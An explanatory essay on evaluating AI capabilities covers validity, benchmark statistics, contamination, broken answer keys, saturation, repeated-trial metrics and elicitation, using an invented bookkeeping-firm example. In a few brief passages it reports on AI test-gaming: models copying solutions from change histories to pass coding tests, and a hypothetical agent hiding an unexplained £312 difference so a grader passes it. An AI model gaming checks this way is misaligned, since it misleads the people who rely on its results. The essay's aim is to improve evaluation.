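# Designing Evaluations of AI Capability for New Skills and Difficult Real-World Tasks

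## What a capability evaluation is and when to believe it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do under stated conditions of tools, time and effort. This may be more than the system did on any one test or tends to do in casual use. AI developers use these evaluations to compare models and decide what to release, and buyers look at the results before they pay. Regulators have also begun to rely on them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the high-risk class have significantly more obligations.

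Machine learning researchers originally evaluated a model by holding back part of their data, training the model on the rest, and checking how well it did on the part it had not seen. The score supported a narrow claim about how the model would do on more data of the same kind. General-purpose models now do work that nobody specifically trained them to do, and researchers now make broader claims about them, including claims of "reasoning" and "human-level" performance. According to Salaudeen and colleagues' account of this history, the gap between what researchers test and what they claim has also grown.

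In an invented example, a joinery firm with nine employees has to close its accounts every month. To make the month's books complete and final, someone matches the bank statement against the recorded payments, investigates entries that don't match, records costs that belong to the month but haven't been billed yet (accruals), and locks the period so that nobody alters it later. The firm keeps its books in a newly released program. A vendor offers an AI agent for the job. The agent has had no previous exposure to the program, and the owner wants to know whether to believe the vendor's test results.

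### The parts of an evaluation

The system tested is seldom a model alone. A language model produces text, and software called a harness gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Together they form an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both the model and the harness. A better harness, or more work on drawing out the system's best performance (elicitation), can raise the score without any change to the model.

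A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a definition of success. For the joinery firm, a task might consist of a bank statement, a folder of invoices, February's ledger and the instruction to close March. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. This can be hard to achieve. If the instructions omit the firm's rule for classifying purchases as equipment or expenses, two accountants may book the same £600 saw differently, and an agent may fail despite making a reasonable choice.

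Each attempt at a task is a trial. An agent's output varies from run to run, so evaluators run several trials. How they should interpret the results depends on how the agent will be used. For example, a business owner whose agent closes the books each month cares about getting through the whole year without an error. An agent that closes a month's books correctly 95% of the time has only about a 54% chance of doing so for all twelve months (0.95^12, if the errors are independent).

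The grader scores an attempt. It can be code, another model applying a rubric (a list of criteria), or a person. Anthropic separates the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Similarly, an agent's message that the books for March are closed is weak evidence until someone checks the ledger.

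A score also needs a comparison, usually a human baseline, which is the score people reach on the same tasks. One real study comes close to the joinery firm's question. Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, hired twelve certified public accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, to work through four month-end closing scenarios. They had to find the right figures in a company's working files and deliver a table of results. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the accountants averaged about 37%, and that most attempts took them between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all twenty of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. It cost $0.21 per rubric criterion met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

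A human baseline, like a model's score, applies to the conditions under which it was measured, so the 37% is not the rate at which accountants get their closes right at work. The task authors had originally built the tasks to defeat AI models, and filled them with realistic requirements that were easy to miss and that compounded, so one overlooked number could ruin a whole attempt. They expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. One task author said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results." The comparison with the model is still fair for work of exactly that kind.

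The last part of an evaluation is the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish three things. The measurement is the figure itself, say 15 problems right out of 20. The evaluation is the interpretation of that figure in its context. The claim is what somebody then asserts, believes or decides. People who make claims from a test often didn't run it and have different interests from those who did. The vendor who calls on the joinery firm, for example, may have run no test at all.

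### Four claims, and three kinds of study

That vendor could make any of these claims:

- The agent passes a set of month-end closing tasks.
- The agent can learn unfamiliar accounting software.
- Bookkeepers work better with the agent than without it.
- Firms that adopt the agent do better.

Each takes more evidence than the one above it, but establishing one does not necessarily establish the others. An agent that can't close a month's books alone could still save a bookkeeper hours. A firm could also buy an excellent agent and gain nothing, because the slow part of its month is waiting for suppliers to send their bills.

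Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of study. A static benchmark tests different systems on the same tasks with the same scoring rule. A human uplift study gives people the same tasks with or without access to AI, using random assignment or a similar method to make the groups comparable. An impact study tracks outcomes such as output, quality and jobs where AI is in actual use. Its researchers control very little, so they have to find a fair comparison in events they did not arrange.

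A benchmark can therefore directly measure whether the agent passes closing tasks, but it includes no bookkeepers, so it does not measure how using the agent affects them. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) give this limitation as the reason for uplift studies, since most evaluation methods compare AI systems with each other and often fall short in measuring what happens to the people who use them. They add that "uplift" is a misnomer, because some of these studies find that access to AI does not improve people's performance.

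A model's success on a benchmark can even make uplift harder to measure. Mercor designed its accounting study to measure how much AI helps accountants. But the models scored perfectly on their own, so an accountant using one could not score higher, and the company compared unassisted people with AI instead. The study therefore provides strong evidence that a model can pass such tasks, but no evidence of how accountants work with one.

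### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of it. Researchers who run experiments with people usually divide validity into four types, following the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts this scheme to studies of AI assistance, and most of the scheme also applies to benchmarks.

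**Construct validity** is how well an evaluation's tasks, measures and conditions represent the construct, which is the thing the claim is about, such as "bookkeeping skill" or "ability to learn software". Suppose the vendor tests learning with a program that looks new but is an old product with renamed menus, and the old product's manual was in the model's training data. The agent scores well by remembering the manual, so its score doesn't measure learning. Mercor's study has a milder version of this problem, as Barton acknowledges. Its tasks tested close reading, searching through files and following instructions, but not talking to clients or knowing which question to ask, which are also part of an accountant's skill.

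**Internal validity** is how well a study shows that the stated cause, and nothing else, produced the result. Suppose half the bookkeepers in a trial get the agent and half work without AI. If some of the second group quietly use a chatbot on their phones, this control-group leakage shrinks the difference between the groups and makes the agent look less useful than it is. When firms choose whether to use AI, a study can make it look more useful than it is.

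MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* summarises research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who analysed transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants. Use of AI-based accounting software was associated with a monthly close 7.5 days shorter. This may not answer the joinery firm's question, because a firm with orderly books and an energetic manager might both adopt new software early and close its months quickly, with no help from the software. In their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie state that the firms in their data had chosen for themselves whether to use AI, and they plan an experiment with about 300 recruited accountants, some with AI assistance and some without. An economist's blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), quotes the pilot result that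 accountants randomly assigned AI assistance completed their tasks faster and categorised accounts more accurately. The pilot is good evidence that AI helps with categorising, but the evidence for a shorter close still comes from comparing firms that chose AI with firms that did not.

**External validity** is how well a result carries over to other people, tasks, settings and times. An agent that can close the books of firms with tidy digital invoices may fail at a joinery where half the receipts were never filed. It may also do well in March but badly in September if the accounting software's interface changes in between. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating any single study as information about one particular configuration of people, task and AI system. This is strict, but reasonable given how quickly all three change.

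**Statistical conclusion validity** concerns whether the data are strong enough to support the conclusion. Claude Opus 5 completed all twenty attempts perfectly, but this doesn't establish that it never fails. A system with a true success rate of 86% would complete twenty independent attempts about one time in twenty. The attempts also covered only four scenarios, and repeating a scenario shows how consistent the model is on that scenario but adds little about closes in general. An agent able to handle only 47% of all closes would pass four chosen at random about one time in twenty. The joinery owner's books are a fifth scenario, so the relevant sample size for the owner is the four scenarios rather than the twenty attempts.

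Paskov and colleagues use only the first three of these in their interviews with sixteen practitioners of uplift studies, because the difficulties the practitioners described had little to do with statistical estimation. They also argue that construct validity comes logically before internal validity. There is little point in proving that the agent caused a rise in some measure before settling whether the measure means anything.

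### From score to claim

These kinds of validity are easier to use as premises in an argument. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends stating exactly what one means to infer from a benchmark score, then the conditions that, together with the score, would imply it. Suppose the agent has passed 46 of 50 closing tasks, and the vendor concludes that it can close the joinery firm's accounts. This argument needs four premises.

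1. The tasks sample the ability that the claim names.
2. The grading tracks success.
3. Nothing other than the ability produced the score.
4. The result carries over to the setting of interest.

The sampling premise fails if the fifty tasks include no half-finished jobs or customer deposits, since a joinery has plenty of both. Somebody who knows the trade has to list what a close involves and compare the list with the test, because the number of tasks doesn't show what is missing.

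A grader can pass bad work or fail good work. An agent that cannot find the source of a £312 difference between the ledger and the bank might post £312 to a miscellaneous account to make the books balance, and a grader that checks only the balance will pass it. In a test that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 was given a flight-booking problem and found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. The grader marked the attempt as a failure because its designers had expected a different solution.

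The score might also have come from luck, an answer file left within the agent's reach, or contamination, meaning that the test material was in the model's training data. The test differed from work at the firm because it gave the agent every document at the start, whereas someone at the firm has to telephone the timber merchant for some of the information.

The sampling and grading premises together make up most of construct validity. Ruling out other causes is a matter of internal validity, or of statistical validity when the other cause is luck. The last premise is external validity. When a premise fails, the score usually still supports a narrower claim. For example, if the tasks contained no customer deposits, the agent may still be able to close the books of a firm that takes none. Salaudeen and colleagues take this view throughout, quoting the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who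 wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### The Olympiad example

The same evaluation result can support some claims better than others. Salaudeen and colleagues suppose that an AI system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. They judge it reasonable to conclude that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but see a much weaker case for claiming that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

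The judgement holds up, though not quite for the reasons given. The argument given for the textbook claim is that Olympiad problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. But the contest is for pupils, who are meant to be able to solve the problems without university mathematics, and a year's paper may contain no linear algebra, so the problems hardly test that ability. The inference is still plausible because we expect anyone who can do hard and inventive mathematics to be able to do routine exercises too. That expectation is fairly safe for people but a guess for an AI system. It is easy to check, though, by giving the system the textbook's exercises and comparing its answers with the answer key.

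Every premise is doubtful when the claim is about expert-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues object that human reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and that Olympiad results are little evidence of these. Their definition may be too broad, since common sense is arguably not part of mathematical reasoning. But even on a narrower definition, experts choose which questions to pursue and notice when an approach is hopeless, and contest scores measure neither skill. Past problems and their solutions are also widely available online, so a system may have memorised some of them. Contest problems are short and certain to have a solution, whereas a research mathematician may spend a year on a question that has none. The system may still reason like an expert, and other evidence may show that it does, but Olympiad scores alone are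 poor grounds for saying so.

In this framework, the evidence an evaluator needs depends on what the claim is about. An evaluator can directly measure a criterion, such as accuracy on the exercises in a given textbook, but can only infer a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. If the claim is about the criterion the test measured, the evaluator mainly has to show that the test covered the relevant content and that the result holds in the setting of interest. If the claim is about a different criterion, the evaluator must also show that the test score predicts the score on that criterion. A claim about a construct requires the most evidence. The evaluator must show that the test agrees with other tests of the same ability, that it does not merely measure a different ability, and that its parts relate to one another in the way the theory of that ability predicts.

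Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a version of the framework for policymakers, reduces this to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which AI companies have used to support claims of "graduate-level reasoning". Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, so a high score is decent evidence that a system can answer similar specialised questions. But Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA that the score predicts performance on later specialised assessments. Nor had anyone compared it with other explicit tests of reasoning, or separated reasoning from memorised knowledge.

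Psychologists who test people have what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how abstract abilities relate to each other and to things one can observe. The Wechsler intelligence scales, for example, tie an arithmetic test to working memory and a visual pattern test to fluid reasoning. Nobody has an agreed map of this kind for AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) works from data instead, using the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to examine whether tests of supposedly the same ability agree and tests of different abilities diverge. This comparison is circular because few benchmarks, if any, have had their construct validity checked, so when a new one agrees with an old one, both may be wrong.

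The psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, on whom Salaudeen and colleagues draw, hold that a test's usefulness for a given decision can be enough to justify using it for that decision. If Olympiad scores reliably predict linear algebra scores, one may use them to make that prediction without first settling what "mathematical reasoning" is. Borsboom and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that validity is a property of the test itself, and that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores.

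The practical view is largely sufficient for the joinery owner. If agents that score well on a benchmark for closing the books have gone on to do so without trouble at similar firms, the owner can act on that record without considering the theory. The practical view is less adequate for the claim that the agent can learn unfamiliar software. Here the score on one unfamiliar program has to predict performance on another, perhaps one not yet written, and past successes support that prediction only if they resulted from the same ability the new program requires.

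## Fixed question sets: what they show and how they wear out

A buyer looking for past results will mostly find scores on static benchmarks. One of the best documented is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In each task, the model receives a project's code as it stood before a past repair, along with a report of the problem, and has to fix the code without seeing the tests that grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

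### The case for fixed tests

Because software does the grading, running such a test again takes little more than computing time. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared 53 models on up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark, using a total of about 1,050 hours of processor time, or six weeks on one high-end chip.

Every system also gets the same tasks. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the SWE-bench leaderboard gives every model the same standing instructions, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out whatever a developer gains from a better harness. Outsiders can repeat the test too. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on a successor benchmark. Anyone can read the tasks in a public benchmark, which is how researchers found most of the faults described below.

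### Sampling error

Suppose the joinery firm's vendor reports that its agent solved 80% of 200 accounting tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks, and estimates how much the score would vary from one draw to another. For tasks scored only as right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so the vendor should report 80% plus or minus about 5.5 points.

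This assumes that the tasks are independent. If they come from 40 client files with five tasks each, an agent that misunderstands how one client codes its expenses may fail all five tasks in that file. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of the values language models express, also recommends for model evaluation. It is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

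1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of tasks per file and ρ is the correlation between results within a file. With five tasks per file and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 tasks give about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, which widens the interval to about 9.6 points each way. Even that interval may be too narrow if the vendor has to estimate the standard error from the results, because the usual formulas understate it when there are fewer than about 50 groups (here, files).

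The correction can be large on real tests. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error barely changed.

The difference between two agents' scores carries the sampling error of both. If each agent solves about 80% of 200 independent tasks, the margin of error on the difference is 7.8 points. But agents that take the same test tend to fail the same hard tasks, so Miller recommends comparing them task by task. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the margin to 5.5 points without adding tasks, though a three-point lead is still weak evidence that one agent is better. Software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates how many tasks a comparison needs. By the standard formula, an evaluator needs about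 900 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an agent that solves 80% of tasks and one that solves 85%, or roughly half as many with the task-by-task method.

These margins account only for chance in which tasks were drawn and how the agent did on them. They would not widen if the answer key were wrong or the tasks came from the wrong pool.

### Narrow coverage

Few benchmarks are random samples of any larger set of tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each article defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

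About a fifth of the articles never defined the ability their benchmark was supposed to measure, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the tasks came from whatever data was easiest to get, and another 27% relied partly on such data. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability.

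The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately (about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

Convenient data can narrow what a test measures in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers. An accounting benchmark made from textbook exercises could have the same problem, because textbook ledgers rarely contain a supplier entered twice under different spellings.

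A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it covers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that a test labelled "reasoning" and a test labelled "knowledge" often ranked models as similarly as two tests with the same label did. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label did.

In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing, because some general ability may raise scores on both and the analysis did not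 separate out its effect.

### Wrong answer keys

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in order to remove bad tasks from an earlier set. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. Many bad tasks survived. In its later audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

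- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the instructions did not specify. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

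The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model kept failing, and not to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had put the error rate at 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If no ordinary solution can pass those 82 tasks, the highest score a model can reach by programming skill alone is about 84%. The leading score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement. Answer keys can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers would reject.

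### Contamination

Contamination is usually unintentional. Developers train models on public text and code, and the repairs behind SWE-bench Verified are public. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over fifteen turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's identifier.

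A model can pass a faulty test by remembering details from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model that had never seen the project could have written a correct fix and still failed. The 84% ceiling therefore doesn't hold for a contaminated model, which makes gains near the top of the scale hard to interpret.

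OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen in training, but it did not estimate how many points this added. Comparing a model's results on tasks published before and after its training data ends can give an idea of the effect. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes one such comparison by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems added later. Buyers can seldom check for themselves whether a model was trained on the test tasks. A 2024 survey cited by Roig found that the developers of only 9 of 30 prominent models had reported how far their training data overlapped with the tests.

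### Training towards the test

A benchmark can become misleading even if none of its questions leak. Developers keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so over many rounds their models become tuned to those benchmarks in particular. They can also train on new tasks that resemble the benchmark's. If the vendor trained its agent on thousands of invented month-end closes, each with a complete folder of invoices, the agent would learn to close the books when every invoice is there, but the training would not teach it to notice a missing invoice and ask for it.

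The overall pace of progress offers some evidence of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training models for such conditions. The other three measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts.

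The explanation is plausible, though WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The gains in programming and mathematics are real either way, but the explanation is a reason not to assume the same gains in work that is harder to check.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the leading models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. Under that definition, a benchmark on which the leading models all score around 30% has stagnated but is not saturated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

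One study of 60 widely used benchmarks measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best agent scores 90% on the 200 accounting tasks and the fifth-best scores 84%. The index is then 0.80, or "high", but it would be 0.04, or "low", with the actual number of tasks. When Akhtar and colleagues tried using the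 actual number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order but only 18.3% remained in the same category. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than their count of saturated ones.

The study also found less saturation in larger benchmarks. This follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The practical advice still holds, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

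### Score gains and ability gains

Equal gains in score on the accounting tasks, such as from 40% to 50% and from 85% to 95%, can reflect different gains in ability, depending on which tasks the agent learned to do. If 50 of the 200 tasks involve matching payments in foreign currencies, learning that one procedure could add 25 points. The last 5 points might require tracing errors through several months of records, which is much harder.

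Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can usually use benchmark scores to determine which of two models is better, but not by how much. The practical value of a point also varies by task. An autopilot that gives the correct inputs 90% of the time is useless, whereas a system that makes a scientific breakthrough on 10% of its attempts would be transformative.

Indexes that combine many benchmarks try to put models on a more meaningful scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

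score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests. It also lets the scale continue after any one benchmark saturates.

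The curve also assigns a size to each gain. With α at 1, raising a score from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 units of capability, while raising it from 85% to 95% takes 1.2. These sizes depend on the choice of curve. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data just as well, and that the method assumes the same basic shape for every benchmark. The units are also a convention. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the 15% difference between them doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

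Lewis concedes that a different curve would leave the broad trend much the same. A more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty than the last, slowing progress could look steady. The index can distinguish slowing progress from steady progress only because of its assumption about the curve.

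An index also relies on the assumption that one number can summarise a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. In their own results, for example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Researchers have not settled how many numbers are needed, and the *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that variously found one, two or three underlying abilities. Any faults in the component benchmarks, including the bad tasks in SWE-bench Verified, also affect the index.

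The same method can work within a single benchmark. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which tests agents on computer science research and development, uses it to place agents and tasks on one scale, where a task's difficulty is the level at which an agent passes it half the time. The resulting index ranks the agents almost exactly as their pass rates do, so it is mainly useful for describing the tasks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests judging the size of an improvement by comparing sample outputs side by side. The joinery owner would probably learn more from two agents' attempts at the same March close than from a ten-point difference in the index.

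### Remedies

**Private test sets** keep questions and answers out of training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were as saturated as public ones, but they had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones. Even without contamination, scores can reach the ceiling because models have improved. The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the answer key, and the faults in SWE-bench Verified would have been much harder to find in a secret test.

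As a compromise, Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's makers keep some of the tasks hidden. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones has probably seen the public ones. But with 100 hidden tasks and a score near 80%, the margin of error on the hidden score alone is about 8 points, so this check would miss mild contamination.

Replacing questions regularly makes memorised answers useless. Roig's benchmark, from the AI company Kamiwaza, generates 570 questions by filling 19 templates with random values and files. Models can still learn the 19 patterns, and the 570 questions reveal less than 570 different tasks would, because questions from the same template overlap, as do tasks from the same client file. Writing entirely new tasks avoids these problems but costs more. The new set may also be harder or easier than the old one, so evaluators must run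 some older models on it before comparing scores across years.

**Audits** find bad tasks, but often late. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. A commenter on *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reported auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

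A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a test with that many broken tasks. One reason is that some of the broken tasks had tests that passed incomplete work. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. An audit should therefore examine successes as well as failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it could not have found lenient tests among tasks o3 reliably passed. Such audits are becoming cheaper as models get better at doing them, and a benchmark's makers could run one before publication.

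**Retirement rules** specify in advance when to revise or withdraw a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting them at the design stage. Otherwise the decision may fall to a company whose own models are on the leaderboard, as it did with SWE-bench Verified. The makers of the accounting test might set one rule to stop ranking agents with it once the top five are within the margin of error, and another to withdraw it if an audit finds faults in more than 5% of tasks. Keeping the two rules separate makes sense because a saturated test with a sound answer key is still useful. If five agents all solve 98% of a good set of closing tasks, the joinery owner can reasonably choose the cheapest.

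## What a score belongs to: model, tools, effort and conduct

A benchmark score depends on the model, its harness, the agent's budget and how the agent behaved during the test. Even when a report specifies all four, a single percentage can represent any of three different quantities.

### Average, best-of-several and every-time success

Suppose the joinery firm's vendor runs its agent three times on each accounting task. The average success rate, often written pass@1, is the share of all attempts that succeed. The vendor could instead report pass@3, the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of three attempts, or pass^3, the share it solves in all three.

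If the agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails a task three times in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). In three attempts, it therefore solves 99.2% of tasks at least once but only 51.2% every time (0.8^3). Two vendors selling this same agent could truthfully advertise scores of 99% and 51%.

An agent's attempts at the same task tend to all succeed or all fail, because some tasks are well within its ability and others are beyond it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. For GPT-5 this was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another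 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 succeeds on half its attempts at the third of tasks with mixed results, its overall average is 50%. It solves 62.5% of all tasks at least once in three attempts and 37.5% all three times. Treating every attempt as an independent 50% chance would give 87.5% and 12.5%.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.5%. It solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If each attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be 94.7% and 24.4%. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) points out that some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the model that graded the work. When that model repeatedly graded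 40 unchanged pieces of work, it both passed and failed six of them.

The joinery owner's 54% chance of a clean year with an agent that closes 95% of months correctly also assumes that each month's result is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds at 95% of firms and always fails at the other 5%, perhaps because those firms take customer deposits. A firm picked at random then has a 95% chance of a clean year, and a single trial close would show the owner which group the joinery is in.

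Best-of-several success is useful when someone can easily recognise a correct attempt. A programmer can run three versions of a repair through a test suite, but a bookkeeper with three versions of the March accounts would have to redo much of the work to find out which, if any, is correct. For an agent that works unattended, every-time success is the better guide, and it can be much lower. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 computer tasks on which the best agent solved 85.2% at least once in four attempts but only 58.6% all four times.

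### Elicitation

A failed task may mean that the agent lacks the ability, or only that the evaluator set it up badly. Elicitation is the work of ruling out the second explanation. METR's procedure for a new model runs roughly as follows:

1. The evaluators try the model on a small development set of tasks and choose a harness that suits it.
2. They fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. A harness might, for example, cut off a long bank statement before the agent has read the last rows.
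3. They set a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
4. They run the agent on a larger, separate test set, six times per task, or about 1,000 runs in all.
5. They look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish.

The two sets of tasks have to be separate. If the vendor rewrote its agent's instructions after every failure on the 200 accounting tasks, the instructions would fill up with advice about those particular clients. The score would rise, but the agent would be no better at closing the joinery's books.

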